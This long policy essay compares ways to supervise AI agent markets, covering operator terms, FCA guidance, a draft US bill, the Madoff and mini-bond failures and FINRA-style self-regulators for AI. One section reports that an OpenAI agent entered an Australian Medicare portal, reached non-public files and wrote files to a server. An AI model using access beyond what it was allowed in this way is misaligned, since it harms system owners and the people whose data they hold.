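This is normal for a standards body, and it would be unfair to expect one to act as a financial supervisor. Individual companies can still police payments. A facilitator could refuse to confirm a suspicious transfer, and companies that hold customers' money may be legally required to check those customers. But a company that refuses a payment may lose it to another that accepts it.

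The design of a standard also affects what others can police. Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss the Model Context Protocol, another agent standard, which connects AI models to outside data and tools. Its developer, Anthropic, first released it without a built-in way to check whether a user had authorised access. Later versions added one but left it optional, so only some developers include it. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that protocol design choices become "de facto governance" where no other rules exist.

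x402 makes payments easier for agents by removing the need for an account, but a website would normally suspend that account if an agent misbehaved. Without one, the agent could return with a new wallet. Payments in USDC also make the economy highly permeable, because the agent's owner can sell the coins for dollars.

### The terms of an agent marketplace

Agoragentic is a marketplace where agents find services, bid for work and pay one another, including through x402. One person runs it as a sole proprietor. Its *Terms of Service* give the operator wide discretion to suspend an account, hide a listing or refuse a transaction if the operator believes the activity is unsafe, fraudulent, "high-risk" or inconsistent with the terms. The operator may also restrict users who become inactive or rely on unsupported features.

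Users may pay platform fees and fees for usage, subscriptions, settlement and moving money between blockchains. The terms name these fees but not the rates, which appear elsewhere, such as in quotes and at checkout.

Agoragentic may block money from moving "where technically possible", which depends on who holds the private key, the secret code that authorises payments from a wallet. If Agoragentic or its contractor manages the wallet, it may be able to stop a withdrawal. If the user keeps the key, as a careful smuggler would, Agoragentic can close the account but the money stays under the user's control.

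Agoragentic's terms give a suspended user no internal appeal. The user can email the operator, wait 30 days for a response and then go to arbitration in New York, or to a small claims court if the claim is small enough. Suppose a design firm paid Agoragentic $300 in fees last year and loses $20,000 of business because of a mistaken suspension. The terms exclude lost profits and cap the operator's total liability at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. To the extent the law allows these limits, the firm could recover at most $1,000, and perhaps nothing. By contrast, a broker suspended by an SRO can ask the SEC to overturn the decision.

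Some of Agoragentic's rules could protect outsiders, while others mainly protect the operator. The second column is an assessment of each rule's effect:

| Rule | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|
| No money laundering, sanctions evasion or market manipulation | Outsiders, and the operator, which could face legal trouble |
| No wash trading, fake reviews or fake demand | Other traders in the market |
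| Owners must set budgets and spending limits for their agents | Owners and the people their agents deal with |
| No copying of listings to build a competing marketplace | The operator |
| Owners must cover the operator's costs if their agents cause a legal claim | The operator |

The protective rules are sensible, but the operator promises little about enforcing them. It says that it "may" monitor and suspend, and that its trust ratings and fraud scores guarantee nothing. It makes owners responsible for supervising their agents. Ordinary terms of service likewise allow an operator to enforce its rules without requiring it to, whereas an SRO is obliged to enforce its own. One person would struggle to watch a busy market in any case.

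Agoragentic has no rule against taking earnings out of the market, and such a rule would make little sense while agents earn a currency that works everywhere. A dealer could lend dollars against agents' future earnings without breaking any rule about the market's boundary. Amazon's and eBay's terms don't address this kind of risk either, since they govern how agents use a shop. If losses in an agent market spread to lenders outside it, these operators would have few rules of their own to enforce.

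The law may require Agoragentic to have a licence. In its terms, Agoragentic says that it does not provide banking or brokerage, but concedes that the legal status of its wallets and payments depends on how the money actually moves and in which country, and "is not resolved by a disclaimer".

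## What can a public supervisor do that an operator cannot, and where does it fail?

A public supervisor can license companies, demand their records and protect people who never accepted any terms of service. An operator's powers come from a contract, so they reach only its account holders. But a supervisor may fail to use its powers. The SEC missed Bernard Madoff's fraud for sixteen years, and the FCA authorised a firm whose main product it did not regulate.

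### Licensing agents that handle money

Agoragentic concedes that a disclaimer can't settle its legal status, and the FCA agrees. On November 24, 2026, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), its guidance for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company can't escape authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament sets the boundary.

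An agent that only gives information may not need authorisation. Once it starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the company behind it must work out which of those activities do. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and advice among the activities that may need authorisation. The FCA expects some products to need it at launch and others to need it later, as they gain new functions. For instance, a software update that lets a shopping agent suggest loans at the checkout might make it a credit broker.

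The guidance explains how the FCA interprets existing law and does not create a new offence. The FCA plans regular updates and an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with companies and policymakers, but had not set a date for the sprint when it published the guidance.

The FCA also has power over agent markets that it does not license, because money leaving them usually passes through a bank that it does license. In the credit market described earlier, the operator could not see the bank transfer that paid for the design firm's credits, but a supervisor could require a bank in its territory to look for similar transfers. So far, the FCA has only asked regulated firms to consider whether they should accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls.

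### Compelling companies to report

Without a legal duty to report, a company can decide when to tell outsiders that its agent has harmed them. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs got into a government portal for Medicare statistics. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the government on September 10, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

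The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and both sides say there is no evidence that it reached patients' records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Albanese also said the model had written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September.

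A reporting duty would have shortened only part of the 84-day delay. OpenAI says it discovered the activity in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and testing. By that account, it was unaware of the breach for roughly 58 days and knew about it for the remaining 26. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the delay by a little over three weeks. To shorten the first two months, a supervisor would have to require companies to log what their agents do and review the logs regularly.

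OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The portal's owner needed to know about the weakness immediately, though waiting for the full facts is understandable. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier in September.

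The government was slow too. Services Australia, the agency that received the email, read it on September 11, told the country's cybersecurity agency on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show further delays in Canberra. Even when a law requires companies to send reports, the agency receiving them needs competent staff to read them.

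No money crossed an economic perimeter in this case, but the same power would matter if it had, because each party to a leak sees only part of it. The operator has the ledger, the bank has the payment record and the dealer has the loan book. A supervisor with authority over all three could combine their records, while the operator could only ask the bank and the dealer for theirs.

### Requiring capital and stopping several markets at once

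A supervisor can require a lender to hold enough of its own money to absorb losses. Suppose a dealer puts in $1 million, borrows $10 million from outside investors and lends the whole $11 million to companies that pledge credits worth $15 million. If the market then collapses, the credits lose half their value and every borrower defaults, the dealer recovers $7.5 million and loses $3.5 million. Its $1 million covers part of that, and the investors, who may never have heard of the market, lose the other $2.5 million.

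If the law had required the dealer to put in $3.5 million and borrow only $7.5 million, the investors would have lost nothing. An operator could demand something similar from dealers with accounts, but not from a dealer who takes credits as security without joining the market.

Supervisors can also coordinate a halt across competing markets. US stock exchanges all stop trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% in a day, except late in the afternoon. The exchanges proposed the current thresholds after the flash crash of 2010, and the SEC approved them in 2012. If one exchange halted alone, its customers could trade on rival exchanges. The operator of an agent market would face the same problem, probably within seconds, if its credits also worked elsewhere. But to coordinate a halt across agent markets, a supervisor would first need to know which ones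 were linked.

The US futures regulator, the CFTC, is still deciding what to do about trading agents. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that in October 2026 its chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for advice. The CFTC scheduled a forum for October 28 on whether and how its framework applies when agents trade for market participants, with an agenda that EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) describes as a set of discussion topics. *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that Selig has also indicated the CFTC may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice.

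Selig's remarks therefore impose no new duties. Existing law still applies when trading firms use AI, as CFTC staff reminded them in December 2024.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The most detailed American proposal comes from Senator Mark Warner. Warner (2026), in *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, would give people a right to use an agent on any online platform with more than 50 million US customers. It is a discussion draft without a bill number, so it binds nobody. It would work as follows:

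1. A company that offers agents registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC may let it vouch for itself at first. The FTC or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.
2. A registered agent may act for a user on the same terms as the user.
3. The platform may set security and privacy standards for agents, but must file them with the FTC, which publishes them.
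4. A platform that turns an agent away under these standards must give the agent's provider its reasons, report the refusal to the FTC and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days.
5. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may grant access if the refusal was arbitrary or lacked support.
6. The FTC can deregister a provider whose agents break their duties, such as acting as the user directed. Every large platform could then refuse those agents.

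Amazon would have to justify to the FTC a block like the one on Meta's agent. Deregistration would reach much further than a suspension by one shop. When the FTC sets a fine, the draft counts each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum is more than $50,000 per violation, so a breach that affected 10,000 users could in theory lead to a fine of over $500 million.

The duties are largely those that Genasci Smith and colleagues want for agents, and no contract or terms of service could waive them. They also bar an agent from causing its user any reasonably foreseeable harm.

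The draft does much less for outsiders. It has no capital requirement and no general duty to avoid harming third parties. Instead, it creates a working group of agencies to propose ways to protect businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes. The group includes the SEC's chairman but not the CFTC. Agents must keep records and show them to their users on request, except for records that a user has told the agent to delete. The design firm that disguised its cash sale could tell its agent to delete the evidence, unless another law required the firm to keep it.

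The draft could even make a large sandbox harder to seal. A platform could set security standards only against threats to itself or to user data, and would have to keep usage limits in proportion to its own costs and risks. It could not justify either by citing danger to the outside economy. A market that let nobody cash out would probably comply, since the draft gives agents no more access than their users have. But a market that let people cash out while holding agents' earnings inside might be breaking the law. Most agent marketplaces today are far too small for this to matter.

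Registration could also overwhelm the FTC, which has little more than a thousand staff. A person who runs an agent only for personal use would count as a provider and have to register. If even 100,000 such people registered, the FTC would have to rely heavily on their own assurances or on certification bodies.

### How the SEC missed Madoff

Madoff ran a well-known New York brokerage and managed money for clients. The investment business was a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. When it collapsed in December 2008, clients' statements showed about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious.

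*Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, by the SEC's inspector general (2009), found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. The agency had carried out three examinations and two investigations, but none established whether his trades had taken place.

The SEC could have checked Madoff's reported holdings with the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the central record of most US shareholdings. On one day in January 2005, a single client fund supposedly held about $2.5 billion of large American companies' shares through Madoff, but his account at the Depository Trust Company contained less than $18 million of them.

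SEC staff came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. Examiners in Washington drafted a letter asking the NASD for independent data on his trades, but did not send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. Examiners in New York later began a similar inquiry without knowing about the first, and learned of it from Madoff. In 2006 Madoff gave enforcement staff his account number at the Depository Trust Company. He later told the inspector general that he had then expected to be caught, and was astonished when the staff did not follow up.

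The SEC had all the legal power it needed to uncover Madoff's fraud. The inspector general blamed inexperienced staff and poor planning for its failure, and found no evidence that senior officials had improperly interfered. But Madoff's standing in the industry impressed some examiners, who accepted answers they should have checked.

Brokers' own regulators, the NASD and then FINRA, also missed the fraud, though they regularly examined Madoff's brokerage. FINRA later pointed out that it had no authority over investment advisers. An operator with a complete ledger would have known at once that the trades did not exist, but Madoff was in effect the operator here, because he kept the records his clients relied on.

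### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance sold "mini-bonds", which are loans from the public to a company, and promised up to 8% a year. It became insolvent in January 2019, owing about £237 million to 11,625 people, or roughly £20,000 each.

A company did not need FCA authorisation to issue its own mini-bonds. The FCA had authorised London Capital & Finance in 2016 for other business, such as corporate finance, which earned the firm almost nothing. The firm used its authorisation in its marketing. Authorisation also let it approve its own advertisements for the bonds, whereas an unauthorised company would normally have needed an authorised firm to approve them.

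Elizabeth Gloster, a retired appeal judge, investigated for the government. The Gloster report (2020) concluded that the FCA had not supervised the firm effectively. Staff had treated the bonds as outside their remit and failed to look at the business as a whole. They had made the firm correct misleading advertisements more than once without asking why the problem recurred. A financial adviser had written to the FCA in 2015 with detailed concerns, and the FCA's call centre gave false reassurance to some members of the public who phoned later.

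The limits of the law explain only part of the failure. The FCA could not license mini-bonds, but it could act against the advertisements and question whether the firm should keep its authorisation. It finally ordered the firm to withdraw its marketing in December 2018. The FCA apologised and accepted all the recommendations Gloster made to it.

The same thing could happen with AI agents. A company might obtain authorisation for an agent that gives financial advice, then use the same app to sell unregulated credits in an agent market. Customers might reasonably assume that the FCA protected both. The FCA now expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of the financial information and advice their models generate. That may help, but customers would not learn from a disclaimer about advice that the credits were unprotected.

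### How often supervisors look

The SEC examines investment advisers far less often than the SEC and FINRA together examine brokers. The SEC staff's *Study on Enhancing Investment Adviser Examinations* (2011) found that the number of advisers the SEC supervised grew from 8,581 in 2004 to 11,888 in 2010, while annual examinations fell from 1,543 to 1,083. The share of advisers examined each year halved from 18% to 9%, or about one examination per adviser every eleven years.

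According to figures that Congress discussed in 2012, the SEC examined about 8% of advisers in 2011, while the SEC and FINRA examined about 58% of brokers. FINRA can raise its members' fees, subject to SEC review, while the SEC depends on Congress for its budget. The 2011 study suggested charging advisers for their examinations, but Congress did not adopt this.

The gap has since narrowed from both sides. Around 2020, the SEC was examining about 15% of advisers a year, or each adviser once every six or seven years on average. By 2026, FINRA had moved some of its lower-risk brokers to a six-year cycle, so the least examined brokers are now examined about as often as the average adviser was then. The SEC's workforce shrank by about 15% in 2025.

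These percentages are a crude measure. The SEC chooses which advisers to examine partly by risk, so its examinations may cover a larger share of customers' money than of firms. Examinations can also be superficial, and Madoff's case suggests that doubling their number would achieve little if nobody checked the firms' answers.

Periodic visits are even less useful for supervising agents that make thousands of trades an hour. A supervisor that visited an agent market once every six years would arrive too late to stop much. It would need continuous data, and staff or software that could interpret it. In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA said it was exploring agents as a "first responder" in its own work.

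### Which failures an operator avoids

The same speech admits that "legislation will never keep up." The FCA can only recommend changes to its perimeter, and those changes can be slow. An official review called for regulation of "buy now, pay later" loans in February 2021. In April 2026, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) still described FCA oversight of these loans as coming soon.

The FCA's review of AI, led by its executive Sheldon Mills, found the existing framework a strong foundation. But the law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that the review also predicted that autonomous systems would put increasing pressure on the regulatory perimeter. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* reports that Mills has called for greater authority and asked the government to examine whether large language models should come under FCA rules.

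An operator has no such delay. It can ban a new kind of trade tonight, in every country where it has customers. It avoids some of the supervisor's other weaknesses too, though seldom completely:

| Cause of failure | How it affected public supervisors | Does an operator avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thin resources | The SEC examined 9% of advisers in 2010 | Partly: software can check every trade, but the operator can cut the budget, as Meta did with its team on Chinese advertisers |
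| Limits on jurisdiction | Mini-bonds needed no licence, and FINRA had no authority over advisers | Only inside its market: it can't reach banks, lenders or dealers without accounts |
| Industry influence | The SEC deferred to the NASD over limits on small trades | No: its largest customers have even more influence, as Binance's did |
| No revenue at stake | SEC staff lost no income while Madoff's fraud continued | Only when a leak costs it money |

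The evidence on industry influence is mixed. Selig and the FCA both consult companies that want to sell agents, and they could hardly write sensible rules otherwise. But these companies have much more time and money to spend on consultations than the people a leak might harm. Neither the Madoff case nor the London Capital & Finance case provides strong evidence that the industry influenced the supervisor's decisions.

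Supervisors were probably less attentive because they had no revenue at stake. Valve was probably thinking of its own losses when it ended the resale of Counter-Strike keys. The FCA, by contrast, lost no sales while London Capital & Finance took people's savings. Taxpayers later paid more than £100 million to compensate many of the investors, and the cost did not come out of the FCA's budget.

A public supervisor also has no revenue to gain by ignoring violations. SEC staff earned nothing by leaving Madoff alone, so better training and an independent check of his trades could have fixed much of the problem. Binance's managers knew who their American customers were and kept them for the fees, so better information would not have changed their decision.

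## Would a supervised self-regulator for AI work better than either?

A supervised self-regulator would probably police agent markets better than their operators do, because it would have a legal duty to enforce the rules and could combine several companies' records. It is harder to say whether it would do better than a public supervisor.

Several people proposed such a body for AI in 2026, modeled on FINRA. Their plans cover testing frontier models (the most advanced AI systems) for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but not markets in which agents trade.

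### Four plans for an AI version of FINRA

Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, made the first of these proposals in April on the legal website Lawfare, in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). A lab that runs longer safety tests releases its models later and loses customers, so competition pushes every lab to test less. If the law required every lab to join one body, the same rules would bind them all, and Congress could exempt their cooperation from antitrust law. Thomas would make the Frontier Model Forum that body. It is an industry group that already included every major frontier lab except xAI.

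Google followed in June with a proposal for a "frontier AI regulatory organization" in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (Google, 2026). On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the Trump administration (reprinted by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*).

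| | Who would pay | Who would sit on the board | What the body could order | Who would supervise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April proposal | The labs, through fees | One director from each lab, plus independent directors | Tests before release, fines, suspension of a model, or in extreme cases a ban on the lab | A new federal agency |
| June framework | Industry | Independent directors and industry representatives | Safety standards and annual audits, at first of a lab's procedures and later of its models | A department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy |
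| July essay | Mostly industry | A group including independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Tests up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first and later a condition of US deployment; possibly a coordinated slowdown | The federal government |
| Treasury plan | Unclear | Unclear, though industry would help set standards | Safety checks on models, with the details unclear | The SEC |

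In late July Thomas revised the design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The labs would now elect their directors instead of getting one each, and independent directors would outnumber the labs' directors by two or three. Thomas also found enforcement the least developed part of the proposals, because they did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen when a lab contested a finding.

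The idea appealed to people who seldom agree. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's plan thoughtful, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct regulation. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but the order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

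On September 29 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord instead. It includes independent audits, and Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, released principles that would give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). As of early December, neither Congress nor the White House appears to have created a self-regulator.

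The accord resembles the securities dealers' voluntary organisation of 1936, which proved too weak to police its market without legal status.

### A dozen labs and their regulator

FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while Thomas expects an AI body to have about a dozen. If twelve labs split the AI body's costs equally, each would provide about 8% of its budget, compared with an average of 0.03% for FINRA's members. The labs would also supply much of the expertise, since few people elsewhere know how to test a frontier model.

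*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares this arrangement to credit ratings. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and the 2008 financial crisis badly damaged public trust in those ratings.

FINRA's record partly supports the worry. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises firms that work on securities lawsuits, so it may be inclined to judge brokers harshly.

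Thomas replies that the money could come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would spread the cost over all their customers and weaken any single lab's influence. Thomas also argues that a supervisor can watch a dozen labs more closely than 3,000 brokers, and that the labs would want their rivals scrutinised because each rule burdens some labs more than others.

The last reply works only when the labs' interests differ. Nasdaq's market makers were rivals too, but they all earned more from wide spreads, and the committees they dominated did nothing to stop the practice. Labs would likewise have little reason to complain about a safety test that was too easy for everyone.

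Nguyen and colleagues want a stricter separation. Labs could pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards, and independent institutions would carry out the tests. Each lab would also commit to several years of funding and model access in a single agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This is a better safeguard than a few extra seats on a board, but somebody else would have to pay for the standards. Congress is an obvious source, but it might not pay enough, judging by how rarely the SEC examines investment advisers.

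The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for a voluntary start to Hassabis's plan but wants a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. Without one, a lab could cooperate until a test threatened an important release.

### Can a private body replace public law?

Graham Steele answers no in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026), an article for the Roosevelt Institute. He thinks a self-regulator could be part of AI regulation but never all of it, and warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

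A coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen made a similar demand in a September letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards, and wanted states to remain free to go further.

Thomas's revised plan meets part of this demand. The supervisor would have to approve every rule. It could also ask the self-regulator for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate. But the labs would still usually write the first draft, and a busy supervisor may simply accept it, as the SEC did with the NASD's limits on small-order trading.

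Steele's warning therefore applies most strongly to the September accord and to Hassabis's body while it is voluntary. A self-regulator with a strong supervisor would be part of public law, much as the exchanges became in 1934.

Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, give a public agency the same industry fees, highly paid experts and faster procedures. But Congress does not let civil servants earn the roughly $1 million a year that a good AI engineer costs, while it has repeatedly given these advantages to private bodies, such as those that oversee the electricity grid and horse racing. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) also defends a self-regulator for AI on grounds of speed, a year after the same outlet published a case for abolishing FINRA.

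This argument is more about American politics than about the merits of private regulators. Britain's FCA, a public supervisor, already charges the firms it regulates. The argument is also weaker for agent markets. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes very scarce experts, whereas matching credit transfers to bank payments mainly takes fraud analysts and data engineers, whom a public agency could more easily afford.

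### The missing supervisor

FINRA operates under a statute that Congress has amended for decades and under a supervisor, the SEC, that has overseen private regulators since 1934. An AI self-regulator would start without a comparable statute or supervisor.

Thomas agrees that only legislation could make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Choosing a supervisor is harder, because neither obvious candidate is a full fit. The SEC knows how to oversee self-regulators but can't evaluate a model's ability to attack computers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the technical expertise, so Thomas would build the supervisor from part of it, but CAISI is part of an institute that sets standards and does not regulate. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job, and Kahn reports a belief that the center had lost influence in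 disputes within the administration.

In August the Cato Institute argued that Congress cannot simply copy FINRA. It doubts that a new AI regulator could hold one all-purpose private body to account, and would prefer several specialised bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field. The federal cybersecurity agency could supervise a body for cyberattacks, and the health department could supervise one for biological risks. CAISI would set a common minimum standard to stop companies from seeking out the most lenient body.

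Dividing oversight among specialised bodies might work for testing models, since a laboratory can test for biological and cyber risks separately. It would be a poor way to police an economic perimeter, because a leak can consist of a credit transfer, a bank payment and a loan, and three specialised bodies might each see only one of them. A similar split hampered the NASD in the MarketXT case.

### The constitutional objection

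American courts let private bodies help regulate only if public officials keep the final say, a rule known as the private nondelegation doctrine. The 2024 Alpine Securities ruling against FINRA relied on this kind of reasoning. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have at least as much power over a lab as FINRA has over a broker.

The Cato Institute thinks this creates a dilemma. If the government supervises the private body loosely, the arrangement may be unconstitutional, but close supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Thomas accepts the need for approval but would limit the delay with deadlines and restrict the supervisor's edits to subjects listed in the statute.

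Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets, makes a more sweeping objection in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026). The Constitution's Appointments Clause says how the government must choose officers who wield executive power, usually by presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. FINRA's staff examine brokers and enforce federal law but are not appointed this way. Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that a copy would be too.

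If Morgan is right, closer supervision would not be enough, because the wrong people would still exercise the power. But Morgan's foundation made this argument in a court brief, and FINRA still operates.

Morgan and Thomas disagree about whether such a body should be independent of the President. Thomas notes that the President can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, following the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*. A private board that the President can't dismiss could therefore protect AI safety rules from swings in politics. Morgan sees power beyond the President's control as the constitutional defect, so protecting the board more from the White House would also make it more vulnerable to Morgan's argument.

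Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, accepts much of the case for delegation, including the government's shortage of experts and its slow procedures, but calls it incomplete. Frazier argues that self-regulation has had recurring failures and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge (Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

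The Cato Institute proposes matching the procedure to the power being used. Private bodies would write technical standards and run tests and audits. A public agency would make, or promptly review, any decision to compel disclosure, impose a fine or shut a company out.

This division could probably work in agent markets. When a transfer looks like a disguised cash sale, the operator can hold it within seconds under its own terms of service. The self-regulator could then investigate, and any expulsion could wait for the supervisor's review because the credits would already be frozen. But if the law required operators to hold transfers whenever the self-regulator ordered it, a court might treat those orders as an exercise of government power too, so the statute should provide for their review within days.

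These objections come from the US Constitution. Another country could create a self-regulator without facing them, though it would have to comply with its own laws.

### A self-regulator for agent markets

None of the four plans would cover the credit market described earlier. Google would leave uses of AI below the frontier mostly to existing law. Thomas would at first require membership only of companies with a model trained using at least 10^26 calculations, and the operator of an agent market may never have trained a model.

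In some ways FINRA is a closer model for agent markets than for AI labs, because it oversees many firms of different sizes that handle customers' money and trade every day. A new body for agent markets would need at least compulsory membership, access to records, stable funding, a public majority on its board and a supervisor that could take over.

Membership would have to be compulsory for anyone who runs an agent market, deals in its credits or lends against them as a business. Otherwise the regulator could not reach dealers who never opened an account, just as voluntary bodies have never been able to reach companies that don't join. Foreign dealers would be harder to control. Thomas would make American companies responsible for the foreign AI models they offer, and banks could similarly refuse payments to unregistered credit dealers. Foreign dealers would have to follow the rules without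 having a vote on them.

Compulsory membership could also drive out small operators. Thomas is not worried about this for frontier labs, because compliance costs little next to the billions they spend on computing. But one person runs Agoragentic, and a rulebook written for large companies could leave the business to those companies, as Steele fears. The law could require very small markets only to register and supply records, and add fuller duties once the credits in circulation passed a set value. It would have to treat linked markets as one, or an operator could split a large market into twenty small ones to stay below the threshold.

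The body would also need direct access to members' ledgers and to the matching payment records. The MarketXT and Madoff cases show why it should not rely on reports from a market's staff or on a suspect's own records. Nguyen and colleagues likewise argue that, without guaranteed access, an independent evaluator of an AI lab can examine only what the lab chooses to show it.

Checking the ledger alone is not enough, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose agents make a million transfers a day, 100 of which are disguised cash sales, and software that examines only the ledger catches 90 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of honest transfers, it wrongly flags about 1,000 a day.

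| Per day (invented figures) | Ledger only | Ledger and payment records |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised sales flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Honest transfers flagged | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of flags that are real leaks | 8% | 90% |

The second column assumes that every disguised sale has a matching dollar payment in the records, and that only one in a hundred falsely flagged transfers has one. An operator working from the first column alone would either freeze many honest owners' credits or stop acting on its alerts.

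Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every lab's models would become a prime target for spies. A body that held every market's transactions would also attract thieves and worry competitors. It should therefore keep only the data it needs for matching and delete the rest on a fixed schedule.

A supervised self-regulator's funding should not rise with trading volume. In the earlier invented example, sealing a market cut its monthly trade from $1,000 million to $600 million. A self-regulator funded by a 0.1% fee on trade would lose $400,000 of its $1 million monthly income by sealing the market, so it would have the same reason as the operator to leave the boundary open.

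Thomas's levy on computing power would reduce but not remove this problem, because agents that trade more also use more computing. The supervisor could more safely set the total budget several years ahead and divide it among members by size. If one market shrank after the body sealed it, the other members would pay slightly more and the body would lose no income. Members also could not threaten to withhold their shares, the way a large customer of an exchange can threaten to move its trades.

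A public majority on the self-regulator's board would guard against the selective enforcement that market makers obtained from the NASD. FINRA is now trying to reverse its own public majority, so the law should require one instead of leaving it to the self-regulator's own rules.

The choice of public directors matters as much as their number. Thomas would require each new independent director to win majorities among both the industry directors and the independent ones, so that neither side could pack the board. But this gives the industry a veto over the directors meant to restrain it. In an agent market, those most in need of protection may be lenders and small firms that never traded there. Some directors should come from these groups, and the supervisor could appoint them without the operators' approval. A politically motivated supervisor could abuse this power, which is the danger Thomas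 wants to avoid. Fixed, staggered terms would be a sensible limit.

Finally, the supervisor must be able to take over. Without that threat, a self-regulator could promise strict checks and carry out few, as in van Koten's version of the game. Thomas would let the supervisor enforce the rules directly against members and punish the self-regulator for neglecting its duty. For example, the supervisor might give the self-regulator 60 days to propose limits on loans against credits, and write the limits itself if the proposal was inadequate or never came.

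The law would have to name that supervisor. In Britain the FCA is the natural candidate, but in the United States the SEC, the CFTC and the FTC could each claim part of an agent market. The chosen agency would need its own live copy of the records, so that it did not depend on the self-regulator for information the way the SEC had depended on the NASD. It would also need practice with the monitoring software, because agents can move money in seconds and an agency new to the software might take weeks to learn it. It could get that practice by running the software itself for a week each year.
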